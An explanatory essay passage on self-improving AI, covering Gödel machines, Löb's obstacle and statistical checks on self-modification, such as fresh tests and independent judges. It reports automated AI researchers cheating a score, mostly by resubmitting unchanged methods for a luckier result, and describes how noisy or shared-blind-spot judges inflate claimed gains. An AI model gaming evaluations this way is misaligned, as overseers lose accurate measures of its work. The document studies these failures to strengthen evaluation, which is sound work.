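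That last requirement prevents the drift that occurred over 20 generations of enhancement, in which each generation approved the next by its own values. A Gödel machine must judge the whole future by its present utility function, so it could not approve a first step if it could predict that the step would lead to a result it rejects.

The utility function itself can change, but Schmidhuber allows this only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. For example, a machine built to find short delivery routes might adopt a cruder measure of distance if it could prove that the computing time saved would lead to shorter routes. It could not reject short routes as a goal. "Improvement" therefore has an exact definition, but if the designers chose a bad utility function, the machine will keep getting better at maximizing it.

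Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, and become much stupider. This is an improvement by the machine's own standard. We might also call it an improvement if a tool became simpler and faster in this way, but we would hardly say that a mind had improved.

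A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us because, where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since people often adopt a new method because it has worked in trials, without proof that it will keep working.

### Löb's obstacle

Such a machine faces a more surprising limit on what it can prove. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares consider a machine with a safe default action. It does something else only if it can prove, in a formal system T of axioms and rules, that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Suppose one alternative is to build a successor that works the same way and uses the same T.

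1. By reading the successor's program, the machine can show that the successor will depart from its default only after finding a proof in T that this is at least as good.
2. To conclude that the successor's choices really will be at least as good, the machine needs another premise, that whatever T proves is true.
3. One instance of this premise is "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to the claim that T never proves that 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent.
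4. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency.
5. So if T is consistent, the machine cannot prove the premise, and it can't approve the successor by this argument. If T does prove the premise, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that 0 = 1.

Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. A machine that reasons in T can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that T already proves. It can't prove that T's proofs are reliable in general, which it would need to do to trust a successor whose proofs it hasn't seen.

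The machine fails to approve the successor only because it requires a proof, even if the successor is safe and almost identical to the current version. Fallenstein and Soares show that Gödel machines face the same obstacle when they evaluate a successor that uses the same axioms.

Adding the missing premise as an axiom, so that the machine trusts itself, could lead to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

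### Partial repairs

One repair uses a ladder of formal systems. The lowest, T0, is ordinary set theory. T1 adds an axiom that T0's proofs are trustworthy, T2 adds one for T1, and so on. A machine that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the machine is back to ordinary set theory and can't approve another successor in this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

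Fallenstein found a better ladder, an endless sequence of systems in which each confirms that the next can be trusted. It works only for claims such as "the machine does not destroy the world", where we can check at any time whether the claim has held so far. These include many safety requirements, and Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to some ways of adding up rewards over time.

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that no repair is needed. Anyone who acts on a proof must already believe, without proof, that their logic is sound, so they should believe a proof in the same logic whoever wrote it. This is sensible when someone can show you the proof. But as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes, a machine that delegates its decisions to a second machine has to affirm in advance every judgement the second might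 make. If it can use that general belief as a premise, the procrastination paradox may return.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, uses probabilities instead of proofs. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and keeps revising them. In the long run it comes to trust its later estimates. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above 80%, is at least about 80%. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms.

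So a reasoner can have good grounds to trust its future reasoning without proving it sound. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody knows how long a machine would have to run it before the long-run results held. It also covers only what to believe, while a system that rewrites itself has to decide what to do. *Embedded Agency*, published three years later, reports that results on Vingean reflection still cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

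### Tests in place of proofs

Engineers have mostly avoided Löb's obstacle by testing changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version takes a coding test and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

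The best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, and the gains came from the program around it, which acquired better tools for editing files and a way to review its own work. These scores are modest by the standards of late 2026, but the experiment showed that a system can find useful changes to itself without proving anything about them.

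Versions that scored worse than their parents also stayed in the archive, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. Zhang and colleagues found that the program did worse when it always had to build on its latest version. An evaluator who rejects every change that lowers the score may therefore miss larger gains.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a version better at coding is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. This is only partly true, since deciding which feature to add is different from writing it. The program made its own changes, but it could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents, so people still decided what counted as an improvement.

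The same is true of a more recent experiment on AI safety. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five worked on a small open model, trying to correct one fault at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Each automated researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

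A method's score on one test is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the untrained model scores 40% and the trained one scores 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five tests for each fault by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This discourages methods that suit only one test.

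The best methods reduced all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied. They also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults those researchers tackled, though the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a system can improve a more capable one, at least when someone else supplies the measure.

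### When the judge has the same blind spot

A system working on a task without such a measure might have to rely on its own judgement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined whether a model that cannot correct an error can recognise a correction. The researchers took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete all accounts.

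Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the spoiled answers. It fixed 95.6% of them when given a user's comment about what was wrong, and 86.3% without the comment. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, tried the same repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out pairs of Qwen3-8B's repairs in which only one had worked, and asked Gemini 3 Flash which repair was better.

The model chose the correct repair 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models fail as judges in the same places where they fail to improve an answer. Another possible explanation is that some errors are harder for anyone to notice. In either case, a model is worse at judging corrections it couldn't have made itself, which are the ones a self-improving system would most need help with.

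A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of repairs made by Gemini 3 Flash. In each pair, only the repair made with the comment had worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the correct repair in 54.6% of cases, and otherwise chose the wrong one or called a tie.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other ways a self-improving model can get feedback without a person assessing each answer. Some methods compare the answer with a known solution, or run a program to see whether it works. Others reward the model for being certain, or for giving the answer it gives most often when asked repeatedly.

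Repetition helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 15 times and counts the majority answer as correct. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If a misconception lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 21% of the time, and training on the majority answers would reinforce it.

Yang and colleagues warn that errors shared by a model and its judge become more dangerous as feedback depends less on independent evidence. The model, the judge and the program that sets the tasks may adapt to one another, so that scores keep rising while performance by any outside measure stays the same or falls. The researchers recommend evaluating the feedback and the tasks separately from the model's ability.

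### How a noisy judge flatters its choices

An unbiased judge can also mislead. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself. Their true values average 0, meaning no gain or loss, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors also average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. Both are normally distributed. The system adopts the change the judge rates highest.

The ratings contain both the true differences and the errors, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating will be about 5.6. But only a fifth of the variance in the ratings comes from true differences (1² out of 1² + 2²), so on average the winner's true value is a fifth of its rating, or about 1.1, and the other 4.5 is luck. About one time in nine, the winner is worse than no change.

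Considering more changes makes the winner better, but it exaggerates the gain even more:

| Changes considered | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

A judge that made no errors would have picked the best of the 100 changes, worth about 2.5. The noisy judge still picks a change that is better than average, which is useful as long as the average change does no harm. But most random changes to a complicated program probably make it worse. If the average change in this example were worth −1.5, the winner would have a rating of about 4.1 and a true value of about −0.4. A system that adopted it would make itself worse while reporting a large improvement.

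Chen and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own results. The best method for each fault was the best of roughly 150, so they describe its score as "biased upwards". Some of their automated researchers deliberately exploited the effect. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One of them called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that reached the top three.

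The errors can accumulate when a system revises itself many times. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let AI agents modify their own instructions and tools. When an agent kept every change that raised its test score, 45.59% of those changes had actually made it worse.

### Fresh tests and independent judges

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new material. In the example of 100 changes, a second rating with an independent error would average 1.1, the true value. A single rating still has an error of 2, so it could easily come out at −2 or 4, but the average of 16 new ratings has an error of only 0.5.

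A test stops being fresh once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues hid one test from their automated researchers, then used it to decide which of the leading methods to examine further. They therefore measured the chosen methods with a third test, a series of simulated conversations that had played no part in the selection. Those methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault.

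Another remedy is to average the ratings of several judges. If four judges rate each of the 100 changes and their errors are independent, the error in their average rating is 1 instead of 2, and the winner is worth about 1.8 instead of 1.1. If half the variance of each judge's errors comes from a mistake they all share, the winner is worth only about 1.3. Copies of one model will usually share more of their error than that, so they help less.

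A system that keeps revising itself also needs a rule for how much evidence to require before accepting a change. Gao and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it on each test question, winning if the new version beats the old one and losing if it does worse. If the new version is no better, no way of betting can be expected to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. So an evaluator who accepts changes only after reaching 20 units will accept a useless one at most 5% of the time.

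That is 5% for each change, and a system may consider hundreds. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. To keep this chance below 5% over 100 changes, an evaluator could allow 0.05% for each, but would then have to reach 2,000 units before accepting anything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such strictness means missing some real improvements.

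Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful. With their method, 2.78% of accepted changes made the agent worse, down from 45.59%, and the agents finished with higher scores than under the stricter statistical rules. To avoid rejecting too many good changes, they allow a small loss, fixed in advance. These losses can add up over a long series, since 20 changes that each lower the score by just under half a point could together lower it by nearly 10 points. As with the self-torturer, the remedy is to compare the latest version with the original.

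Their guarantee also assumes a limit on how much reusing questions can make a change look better than it is. An agent that has seen its earlier results may propose changes that suit those particular questions, so Gao and colleagues demand more evidence when questions are likely to be repeats. Writing new questions is safer when it is easy to do.

None of these methods corrects a test that measures the wrong thing. If a test favours long explanations, a long-winded version will also win on new questions, and judges who also prefer long explanations will agree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research by AI could fail in this way even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Much of this research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could convince both people and machines yet contain a serious error that none of them notices. Models'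 poor results on TASTE, which had them choose between research proposals, suggest this worry is reasonable.

The laboratory's staff can at least avoid being fooled by luck. Suppose the system proposes 100 revisions, and the staff test each one on 500 newly planted errors. If every revision is exactly as good as the old version, which finds 61% of errors, the highest score will still be about 66.5%. The staff should test the winner again on 5,000 errors they have set aside. If the winner is no better than the old version, its score will very probably fall to within 1.4 points of 61%, and the staff can discard it, however highly the system rates it. They will then need new errors for the next round.
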